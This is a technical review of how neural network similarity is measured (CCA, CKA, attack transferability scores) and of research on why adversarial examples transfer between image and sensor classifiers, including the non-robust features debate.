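To compare a layer of one network with a layer of another, a researcher runs the same N images through both networks and records the two layers' activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The researcher then subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weighted combination of neurons in one layer and the combination in the other that correlate most strongly across the images:

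ρ₁ = max over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb)

Canonical correlation analysis takes a weighted sum of each layer's activations and chooses the weights that make the two sums as correlated as possible. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common score is the average of the squared correlations. Multiplying either layer's activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the score, because the weights can change to compensate.

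*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) showed that a similarity measure is useless for layers with more neurons than there are images if invertible linear transformations of a layer's activations leave it unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has this problem. A neuron's activations across N images, shifted to average zero, have only N − 1 free values, so linear combinations of N − 1 independent neurons can reproduce any pattern across the images. Every correlation is then 1, even between a trained network and random numbers. A variant called SVCCA reduces each layer to its main directions of variation before applying CCA.

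Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX measure how strongly each neuron in one network varies with each neuron in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer or rescaling all of it leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction does not. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second network is identical except that one neuron's activations are ten times as large and its output weight is a tenth as large. The two networks give the same output for every input, and CCA gives them a perfect score. Their CKA is only (10² + 99)/(√100 · √(10⁴ + 99)), or 0.20.

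Nearest-neighbour measures are more local. For each image, the researcher lists the k images with the most similar activations in each network and counts how many appear in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average count divided by k. Another version divides by the number of images in either list. If five of ten neighbours match, the first score is 0.5 and the second is 5/15, or 0.33. Both versions ignore distances beyond the neighbourhood, so two groups of images could lie close together in one network and far apart in the other without affecting the score.

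The simplest functional measure is agreement, the share of images that both networks label the same way. Agreement depends heavily on accuracy, since two networks that are each 80% accurate must agree on at least 60% of images. This makes it hard to tell good classifiers apart by their ordinary predictions.

### A score built from transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, proposed a score called Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT). They take the n images that networks A and B both classify correctly, attack each image once on A and once on B, and show each altered image to the other network:

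SAT(A, B) = ln max{c, 100 · (F_AB + F_BA) / 2n}

Here F_AB is the number of attacks built on A that fool B, F_BA is the number built on B that fool A, and c is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose both networks classify 4,000 images correctly, 1,200 of A's attacks fool B, and 800 of B's attacks fool A. The mean rate is 2,000/8,000, or 25%, and the score is ln 25 = 3.22. Two identical networks would score ln 100 = 4.61 if every attack fooled the network it was built on.

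Averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric but hides how they differ. The score would still be 3.22 if 1,900 of A's attacks fooled B and only 100 of B's fooled A. The logarithm also gives more weight to differences between low rates, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

The score still depends on how fragile the networks are. If attacks on a robust network succeed only 40% of the time, that network scores ln 40 = 3.69 against itself. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can violate their assumption that attacks on the source succeed. SAT also has no noise control, so fragility can raise the scores of ordinary networks.

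### Comparing 69 classifiers

Hwang and colleagues applied SAT to 69 ImageNet classifiers, using projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on 5,000 images. They chose networks with accuracies between 79% and 83% and excluded any trained on extra data or on another model's outputs. All 69 therefore learned from the same photographs, so data statistics alone cannot explain why some pairs score higher than others.

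The team sorted the networks into ten clusters by their scores. One cluster contains ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ten other convolutional networks, most of them close relatives of ResNet. Another contains several standard vision transformers and two networks, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, that divide the image into patches of the same size but process them differently. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, is in a cluster of mostly transformers, including Swin-T, that begin by dividing the image into 4-by-4 patches. The clusters reflect how a network first processes the image as well as its general type.

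To find out which design choices matter most, the team described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict SAT from the differences between two networks' components. The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer or another type) was the most important predictor. The design of the first layers and the input resolution mattered about as much as basic components such as activation functions. The effect of resolution may be partly an artefact, because the team resized attacked images when two networks took inputs of different sizes.

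The 69 networks also differ in training. To separate its effect from that of architecture, Hwang and colleagues compared networks that share an architecture. The table gives the average SAT, with the approximate corresponding transfer rate in brackets.

| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
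| Training method, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes more difference than training. But for ResNet-50, changing only the training method accounts for most of the drop from 4.23 to 2.73. The comparison may exaggerate this effect, because it included unusual methods, such as training with a billion unlabelled images, that the team excluded from the set of 69. Training all the architectures with the same method would give a clearer answer.

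An average of 15% may also have little to do with what the networks have learned. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the team compared a fully trained network with less trained ones. The score was 2.84, or about 17%, with an untrained network (epoch 0) and 4.46, or 86%, with one trained for 20 epochs. CIFAR-10 has smaller images and only ten classes, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet, but they suggest that low scores should be judged against a baseline from untrained networks.

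### Testing the score against other measures

There is no known true value for the similarity of two networks, so the team compared SAT with other measures indirectly, using ensembles. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which helps most when the networks make different errors. If the networks in a cluster really are similar, an ensemble drawn only from that cluster should help little.

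Five networks from a single SAT cluster made 12.6% fewer errors as an ensemble than they did on average individually. The gain was 13.7% for clusters based on an earlier measure, which compares networks' labels across flat slices through triples of images, and 14.4% for clusters based only on the list of components. Five networks chosen at random gained 14.0%. The smaller gain within SAT clusters shows that SAT identifies networks that make the same errors, and that it does so better than a description of their design. SAT barely helps in choosing diverse networks, because five networks from five different SAT clusters gained 14.1%, only 0.1 percentage points more than a random choice. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and the gain from combining two networks was −0.32.

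SAT's results also varied about half as much from sample to sample as those of the measure based on slices, with a similar amount of computation. The inter-boundary distance of Tramèr and colleagues often failed to converge on these networks, so the team could compare it on only eight of them.

SAT scores from projected gradient descent on the same eight networks correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger attack, and were consistent with scores from attacks designed to transfer. This is surprising because the choice of attack changed transfer rates so much in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The two results are compatible if a stronger attack raises the rates for most pairs but largely preserves their order. Transfer would then be more useful for ranking pairs of networks by similarity than for measuring how similar any one pair is.

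### Does CKA predict transfer?

None of these comparisons uses activations. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer more between networks with similar activations, using 20 convolutional networks and 14 attack settings. For each pair of networks, they computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then averaged the results. Researchers have also asked whether jailbreaks transfer more between language models with similar activations.

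The averages ranged from 0.32, for VGG11-BN and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, for SqueezeNet 1.1 and MNASNet 0.5. The range is narrow partly because the method also compares the first layers of one network with the last layers of the other. Klause and Bunzel therefore tried a second score that compares only layers at similar relative depths. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and gave high similarity within families such as VGG and ResNet, but it predicted transfer no better than the first score.

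No attack's success correlated consistently with similarity across all the networks. AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets showed signs of a correlation, but the ResNets and RegNets did not. Some of the highest correlations came from attacks built on AlexNet, but those attacks' success rates differed by only about 7 percentage points between targets.

A decision tree gave better results for some attacks. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and used it to predict the success rates in the rest. For targeted black-box attacks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point. For targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for very small perturbations, 91% were that close. For all targeted attacks together, only 8% were, and the tree did slightly worse than predicting the average every time.

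Klause and Bunzel could not explain the difference. The successful predictions may have little to do with similarity. The tree also received each network's layer count, which could identify many of the networks, and most targets in the test data probably appeared in the training data too. It could therefore have learned how vulnerable each target is and made its predictions without using CKA. Training a tree on layer counts alone would test this.

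The success rates are also odd. Targeted projected gradient descent transferred 75% of the time and the untargeted version only 46%, the reverse of what other experiments found. Several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on other networks, although attacks averaged 87% on the networks they were built on. Klause and Bunzel may count success differently from other researchers, so their results are weak evidence against a link between CKA and transfer. They did find that small networks tended to be better sources and large networks easier targets, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' account. No symmetric measure can predict this difference.

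### Ears, tails and inverted images

Olah and colleagues' objection that detectors for different things can have strongly correlated activations applies to CKA. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network with a neuron that responds to cat ears and another with a neuron that responds to cat tails.

Jones addresses this by comparing the networks on images in which ears and tails no longer occur together. Jones takes a photograph of a toucan and one of a cat, then changes the toucan photograph's pixels by gradient descent until the first network's activations match those for the cat. Only patterns that this network uses help to reduce the difference in activations. If it detects tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, which activates the tail neuron in the first network but not the ear neuron in the second. Jones reports an average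 CKA of 0.67 between nine ImageNet architectures on ordinary photographs, and much lower values on these altered images.

Computing CKA on inverted images is closely related to a transfer experiment. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows that an inverted image from a standard network looks almost exactly like the photograph it started from. For example, a person still sees a toucan, while the network's activations are those for a cat. Such an image is essentially a targeted adversarial example, and CKA tests whether it transfers to a second network's activations. The low CKA values therefore fit the low rates of targeted transfer between ImageNet networks. They also suggest that much of the similarity CKA finds on ordinary photographs comes from patterns that occur together in the data.

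### Robust networks

By contrast, Jones, Springer and colleagues report in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) that adversarially trained networks of different architectures become more similar on inverted images as they become more robust. They suggest that requiring robustness restricts what a network can learn so much that different architectures end up with nearly the same representations. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues used essentially the same method on CIFAR-10 in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) and also found high similarity between adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs.

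Jones and colleagues also found that a robust network's representations overlap with those of many non-robust networks, though the overlap is not equal in both directions. This may help explain why slightly robust networks are good sources for transfer attacks, an effect that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied in *Uncovering Universal Features*.

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with three representational measures besides CKA and two more datasets. On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness, so the result there doesn't depend on using CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, similarity on inverted images still rose, but on ordinary photographs only the nearest-neighbour measure rose significantly.

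They also found that robust networks agreed less often than standard ones about the labels of ordinary photographs. Robust networks are less accurate, which gives them more room to disagree, but this doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. The team replaced the final layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same activations. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, yet most pairs agreed more often. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from the original final layers, which classified similar activations differently. Global similarity measures such as CKA, computed on the activations just before that layer, were slightly higher for photographs on which the networks disagreed.

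### Why the measures disagree

Transfer and CKA can also disagree because CKA gives little weight to activations that vary little on ordinary images. Suppose two networks share ten uncorrelated neurons with a variance of 1, and each also has an eleventh neuron, with a variance of 0.01, that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Their CKA is 10/10.0001, or 0.99999. But if each network's output depends heavily on its eleventh neuron, an attacker can change that neuron in the first network by many times its usual range and flip the first network's answer without affecting the second's. Adversarial perturbations could well exploit such neurons, since they push a network into states that ordinary images rarely produce.

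High CKA with little transfer therefore suggests that two networks organise ordinary photographs similarly but depend on different details, like the ears and tails. High transfer with low CKA may mean that the networks compute the same function with differently scaled activations, as in the example with 100 neurons, or that the target is so fragile that almost any structured perturbation fools it. Even high values of both would not show that the networks contain the same features, because different but correlated features could raise CKA while the attack exploited something else.

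### Attacks that transfer only to copies

Similarity scores also don't show where a similarity comes from. To help companies detect stolen models, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for adversarial examples that transfer to copies of a network but not to networks trained independently. In their experiments, a typical copy starts from fresh random weights and learns from labels assigned by the source network, while an independent network learns from the true labels. The main difference between the two groups is therefore whether a network learned from the source network's outputs.

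They call an altered image x "conferrable" if copies give it the source's wrong label t and independent networks do not:

Confer(x) = P(copy answers t) · (1 − P(independent network answers t))

To find such images, they trained 18 copies and 18 independent networks on CIFAR-10, searched for perturbations that maximise this score, and kept those that scored at least 0.95. They then tested the images on networks not used in the search. At the smallest perturbation limit, 0.01 of the pixel range, the copies gave the intended wrong label 85% of the time and the independent networks 42%. At the largest limit, 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%. Larger perturbations transferred better to both groups but separated them less well.

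In a test with 100 images, Lukas and colleagues' method distinguished new copies from independent networks perfectly. An older method that uses images close to the source's decision boundary barely separated the two groups, with success rates of 17.6% on copies and 16.3% on independent networks. Whether transfer reveals lineage therefore depends on which of the source's weaknesses the attack exploits. Lukas and colleagues selected weaknesses that do reveal it, so the 43-point gap shows that copies inherit some of the source's weaknesses but not that they inherit most of them.

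The independent networks' 42% is far above the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would give, partly because the search often settled on pairs of similar classes, such as cat and dog, which networks tend to confuse anyway. Shared training images also contribute. Independent networks trained on CINIC, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10, gave the source's wrong labels significantly less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. But copies trained on CINIC images labeled by the source gave those wrong labels more often than the CIFAR-10 copies did, even though the CINIC copies were less accurate on ordinary images.

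However, a low transfer rate does not rule out that one model was derived from another. Lukas and colleagues made copies of a source model by adversarial training from scratch, using the source's labels. At a perturbation limit of 0.025, these copies gave the intended wrong label only 15% of the time.

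## Training on relabelled adversarial images

In Lukas and colleagues' tests, independent networks shared many of the source network's weaknesses, although none had been trained on its labels. Ilyas and colleagues attribute such shared weaknesses to non-robust features in the data. Their main evidence comes from training new networks on adversarial examples.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

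As before, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1, so that the average E[y · f(x)] over the data is positive. The team scales every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary images, but worst-case perturbations make this correlation negative, so that on average the feature indicates the wrong class.

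For example, suppose every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.01 higher than average in one class and 0.01 lower in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single value then barely helps to identify the class. But the average of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√3,072, or 0.0036, so classifying images by whether this average is high or low is correct 99.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every value 0.02 (about 5/255) toward the other class turns +0.01 into −0.01, and the same rule is then wrong 99.7% of the time.

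Standard training reinforces any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not a person could see it.

### Images that look mislabelled

The team first separated the two kinds of feature by inversion, the technique Jones later used to compare networks. They gave each inverted image the label of the photograph whose activations it matched. When they inverted an adversarially trained network, a new network given standard training on the resulting images reached 85% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 48% under attack. When they inverted a standard network, the images still looked more like the photographs they started from, and a new network trained on them reached 88% accuracy but less than 1% under attack.

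The better-known experiment uses ordinary targeted attacks:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each image, and perturb the image until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

The training images look mislabelled to a person. For CIFAR-10, the perturbations changed each pixel value by about 0.9% of its range on average (root mean square). The team chose the target classes at random in one version and, in the other, moved every class to the next one in the list, so that every cat was labelled "deer". The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs.

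| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals in nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures depend heavily on one group, because 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs.

The next-class scheme is the stricter test. Every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call cats deer and would mislabel ordinary photographs. The new network gave the true label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the team used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. An adversarially trained network gives an attacker few faint patterns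 to exploit, and the new network evidently learned the visible shapes.

### From shared data to shared weaknesses

If a network can learn to recognise real cats from perturbations alone, the perturbations must contain patterns that predict "cat" in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that any network trained on similar photographs is likely to learn much the same patterns, so an attack that reverses them in one network will also fool another.

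The relabelling experiment doesn't establish the last part of this argument, because the new network learned the faint patterns from a training set in which they were the best guide to the label. It might have relied on them less if it had trained on ordinary photographs, where visible shapes also predict the label.

To test the link with transfer, the team trained five architectures on the next-class set built with a ResNet-50. They also trained ordinary networks of the same architectures and measured how often attacks built on the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool, including with targeted attacks. This would be expected if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the patterns that the ResNet-50 uses. But five architectures is a small sample, and some may be more sensitive to fine detail of any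 kind, which would help them learn from faint patterns and also make them easier to fool.

Even if the account is right, it supports only the weakest meaning of "shared features", that the models rely on the same patterns in the data. Tramèr and colleagues' XOR experiment fits this, since attacks stopped transferring when two models relied on different patterns. Two networks may still detect the same pattern in different ways, since networks with different internal features can compute the same function.

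### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with the team's replies. Much of the discussion was about whether adversarial examples are "features", meaning reversals of patterns that actually predict the label, or "bugs", meaning flaws in a trained network unrelated to such patterns. Such flaws could come from overfitting, for instance, or from superposition, as a rival account proposes.

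Transfer alone is inconclusive. It follows from the features view, but networks that learn the same task by the same method could also acquire the same bugs. The relabelling result is much harder to explain as a bug, because a flaw unrelated to the data shouldn't help a new network classify ordinary photographs.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that bugs exist as well. He perturbed each image x to minimise

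L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where x′ is the altered image, f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class, and the fᵢ are ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. He then tested transfer to a new ResNet-18 that was not among the ten, and repeated the next-class experiment. These are his results on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8/255:

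| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target label on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Target label on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| True label, after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted label, after training on the altered images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transferred. A new network trained on the relabelled images learned almost nothing about the true labels from these perturbations, and instead learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

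In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link with transfer, since perturbations that don't transfer also don't teach a model anything useful, and his set fits the trend they had found across architectures. This is a fair point, but the second term of Nakkiran's formula rewards patterns of the true class, so his images may contain extra evidence for that class. That would make it easier for a model to learn to associate those patterns with the wrong label.

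Nakkiran's figures for the ordinary attack also qualify the original result. His new network predicted the shifted labels more often than the true ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse. When he limited the perturbation's length instead of each pixel's change, the network predicted the true labels more often, 33.2% to 27.3%. Whether a network relies more on faint patterns than on visible shapes therefore depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

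Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. It contains all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tell the two classes apart even under very large perturbations. But after a ResNet-18 was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, attacks that changed each pixel by only 0.01 changed its answer for almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. Nakkiran did not test whether these attacks transfer.

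Nakkiran objects that the formal definition makes non-robust features too easy to find. Anyone can take a robust feature, such as visible fur, and add a quantity that is unrelated to the class but changes greatly under a tiny perturbation. The sum is still useful, but no longer robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that such features can't explain the next-class result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the visible fur would still indicate the original class, and the new network would learn to associate fur with the wrong class.

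### Visible cues in the random-target set

The random-target set has its own weakness, because an attack can also shift robust features slightly. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them before the attack. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned label, and a network can learn from this small correlation that high values mean "cat", which is true of ordinary photographs. If every cat is instead labelled "dog", the attack only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, and the network learns that high values mean "dog".

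In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier using only ten features from a robust linear model. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the next-class set. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the ImageNet result, and the original paper's figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.) Robust features alone can therefore produce about a quarter of the original gain over the 10% expected from guessing. The true share could be larger, since Goh tried only linear features.

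Engstrom and colleagues called the concern valid and said it was one of their reasons for designing the next-class set. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result. Park and colleagues' comparison of universal and ordinary perturbations used random targets, so the same caution applies to it.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) interprets the result as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The labels in the relabelled set are the first network's predictions for the altered images, so they contain information about that network.

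To show that the perturbations are unnecessary, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, until it was 63% accurate. He took the 18,768 training images it got wrong, left them unaltered, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

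Wallace also tested a case with no general pattern to learn. He assigned random labels to 32 random points in the plane, trained a small network to fit them all, and trained a second network on the first one's adversarial examples. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, so it had partly recovered the first network's decision boundary.

The original team replied that the effect also occurs between different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the attacked network's weights. They argued that it must be learning the features the attacked network used, as they had hypothesised. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the attacked network's answers just as well, but a new network trained on those images doesn't recover the attacked network's behaviour.

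This reply shows that agreement with the old network isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Wallace's main point. The second network learned from the first one's answers, which makes this a case of lineage, so its success isn't evidence that separately trained networks converge. The relabelling experiment does show that the first network's attack patterns, when made in the ordinary way, carry information about real photographs.

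### Other training objectives

If the patterns belong to the data, one might expect them to help networks that learn in other ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with ordinary supervised training and three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove added noise.

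They used the inversion method to build a robust and a non-robust version of each dataset, trained a network on each version, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with the same kind of training on the original images. The table gives three of these ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

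| Training | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four kinds of training was 79% for the robust version and 31% for the non-robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training objective and are not "real" features.

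A less drastic explanation is that the patterns are real regularities of photographs, but methods that train without labels ignore them. A network trained this way has little reason to keep a faint pattern in a picture that visibly shows something else. Contrastive training also distorts the images heavily, and diffusion training adds noise, which could wipe out the pattern before the network can learn it. The labels in the non-robust version depend on those patterns, so the linear classifier has little information for predicting them. The result doesn't bear directly on the next-class experiment, since Li and colleagues used images made by inversion.

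Under either explanation, networks that learn different patterns should share fewer attacks. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with different training objectives, even when the architecture was the same. This suggests that a shared training objective can matter more for transfer than a shared architecture.

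The gap depends partly on how the attack is built. In a test on CIFAR-10, an attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 79% to 70%. A simpler attack, which moved the network's output as far as possible from its original value, reduced it to 33%, but a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to less than 1%. Universal perturbations can also transfer between training objectives. *X-Transfer Attacks* found that one built on ImageNet classifiers considerably impaired CLIP encoders, which learn from captions.

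### Telling bugs from features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use transfer to estimate how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs and how often they exploit features. They train four more networks with the same architecture as the attacked network but different starting weights, and average their outputs. They then measure how far this average moves when the attacker alters an image, and divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image had really changed class, while a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network.

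On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs. With larger perturbations, most attacks changed patterns that the other networks also used. This fits the earlier finding that attacks that stop at the smallest successful perturbation hardly transfer. Adversarially trained networks were well protected against bugs, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed perturbations of about 32/255 to exploit the patterns these networks relied on.

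The score is based on the assumption that transfer comes from patterns in the data, so it can't prove this. A perturbation that exploits a weakness in the shared architecture would also affect all four networks and count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on transfer. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, but examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time and returned to the original label 86% of the time. The attacked network had trained with the same random changes, so patterns it learned from the data should survive them, as the ordinary perturbations did.

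Non-robust features also appear in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of these images. On tissue slides, the new network reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing and 89% for a network trained on the original images. Visible cues may explain some of this accuracy, as Goh's result suggests. The old and new networks also had the same architecture, so the experiment doesn't test whether different architectures learn the same patterns.

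Mouton and colleagues then blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted the test images. On the tissue slides, the network with standard training was 25% accurate and the one with adversarial training 46%, although standard training had given higher accuracy on clean images. They attribute the drop to the standard network's reliance on non-robust features. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), such features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs. If two networks rely on the same features, they could make the same mistakes without any attacker.

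## Changing the data or the training and watching transfer change

Most transfer experiments compare networks that differ in several ways at once. A more direct way to find the cause of transfer is to change only one thing, such as the training data, and measure the transfer rate again.

### Motion sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, varied the data for models that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from a body-worn accelerometer. They used three public datasets: UCI, from 30 people with a phone at the waist; MHEALTH, from ten people with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle; and Daily Log, from seven people going about their normal day.

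The table compares attacks that take repeated gradient steps and may change each input value by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first three rows, the source is a neural network and the targets are five other kinds of model, such as decision trees, trained on the same dataset. In the last two rows, both models are convolutional networks of the same design, trained on different datasets.

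| Training data | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| UCI for both | 84–90% | 25–42% |
| MHEALTH for both | 80–86% | 5–72% |
| Daily Log for both | 52–80% | 0–6% |
| UCI for the source, MHEALTH for the target | 8% | 0% |
| Daily Log for the source, UCI for the target | 33% | 6% |

Transfer was usually much weaker across datasets. But when each value could change by 0.9, almost half its range, a one-step attack built on Daily Log fooled the UCI network 83% of the time. Without a noise control, it's hard to know how much of this is general disruption rather than transfer.

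The comparison also changes more than the data, since the models in the first three rows received 45 summary statistics of each recording, while the convolutional networks received the raw signal. Some of the "transfer" across datasets also can't be transfer. One targeted attack from Daily Log to UCI produced the chosen label, "sitting", on only 0.4% of inputs to the source network but 11.5% of inputs to the target network. The UCI network probably labels many Daily Log recordings "sitting" without any attack.

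Sah and Ghasemzadeh's tests of sensor position change fewer things, because the people, activities and network design stay the same. Untargeted attacks built on the wrist sensor's network fooled the chest network up to 90% of the time or slightly more, and targeted attacks produced the chosen label up to 80% of the time. From chest to ankle, untargeted attacks worked at most about 40% of the time and targeted attacks almost never worked. But the target networks correctly classified only 19% to 24% of unaltered readings from the other sensor, so these rates have the same problem.

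### Photographs with no classes in common

Image experiments can avoid this problem by attacking only photographs that the target classifies correctly. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, using source and target networks that shared no training photographs or classes. They grouped ImageNet categories into 30 broader classes, then trained the source networks on 15 of them and six target networks of various designs on the other 15.

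The source networks have no "snake" class, so an attacker cannot aim at it directly. The team therefore showed photographs of the source's classes to a target network and noted its answers. It often labelled lizards "snake", for example. They then altered other photographs until the source networks' hidden activations looked like those for a lizard, and counted how often the targets answered "snake". The limit was 16/255, and a random wrong answer would match the chosen one about 7% of the time. These are some of the pairs with the strongest links on ordinary photographs:

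| Class imitated on the source | Answer sought from the target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | Terrier or retriever | 69% |
| Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 65% |
| Lizard | Snake | 57% |
| Insect | Beetle | 32% |
| Musical instrument | Clothing | 9% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 2% |

In a second split, the classes on the two sides had less in common, with all the dogs on the source side, for example, and all the cats on the target side. The average success rate over the tested pairs was 21%, compared with 33% in the first split. An attack on the source's output instead of its hidden activations averaged no more than 14% for any pair.

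The team also attacked networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, using source networks trained on ImageNet. For eight classes found in both datasets, such as "fountain", the average targeted success rate was 44%. For twelve classes that are only related, such as "coral reef" in ImageNet and "deep ocean" in Places365, it was 26%. A random wrong answer would match the target 0.3% of the time. Networks trained on different photographs, with mostly different labels, evidently respond to some of the same patterns.

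The links between classes were much the same for target networks of different designs, which suggests that they come mainly from the data. But a link on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee transfer. The targets often labelled boats "large vehicle", yet they almost never gave that label to photographs altered to resemble a boat to the source. Transfer also depended on the starting photograph. With the same networks, the attack towards "snake" worked on 84% of monkey photographs but only 32% of clothing photographs.

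### Why a change of data cannot settle the question

If transfer comes from shared data statistics, it should fall when the second network learns from different data, because the new data contain different predictive patterns. But it should also fall if transfer requires similar internal features, because a network trained on different data will develop different detectors. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute their results to the overlap between non-robust features, but their experiments can't rule out the other explanation.

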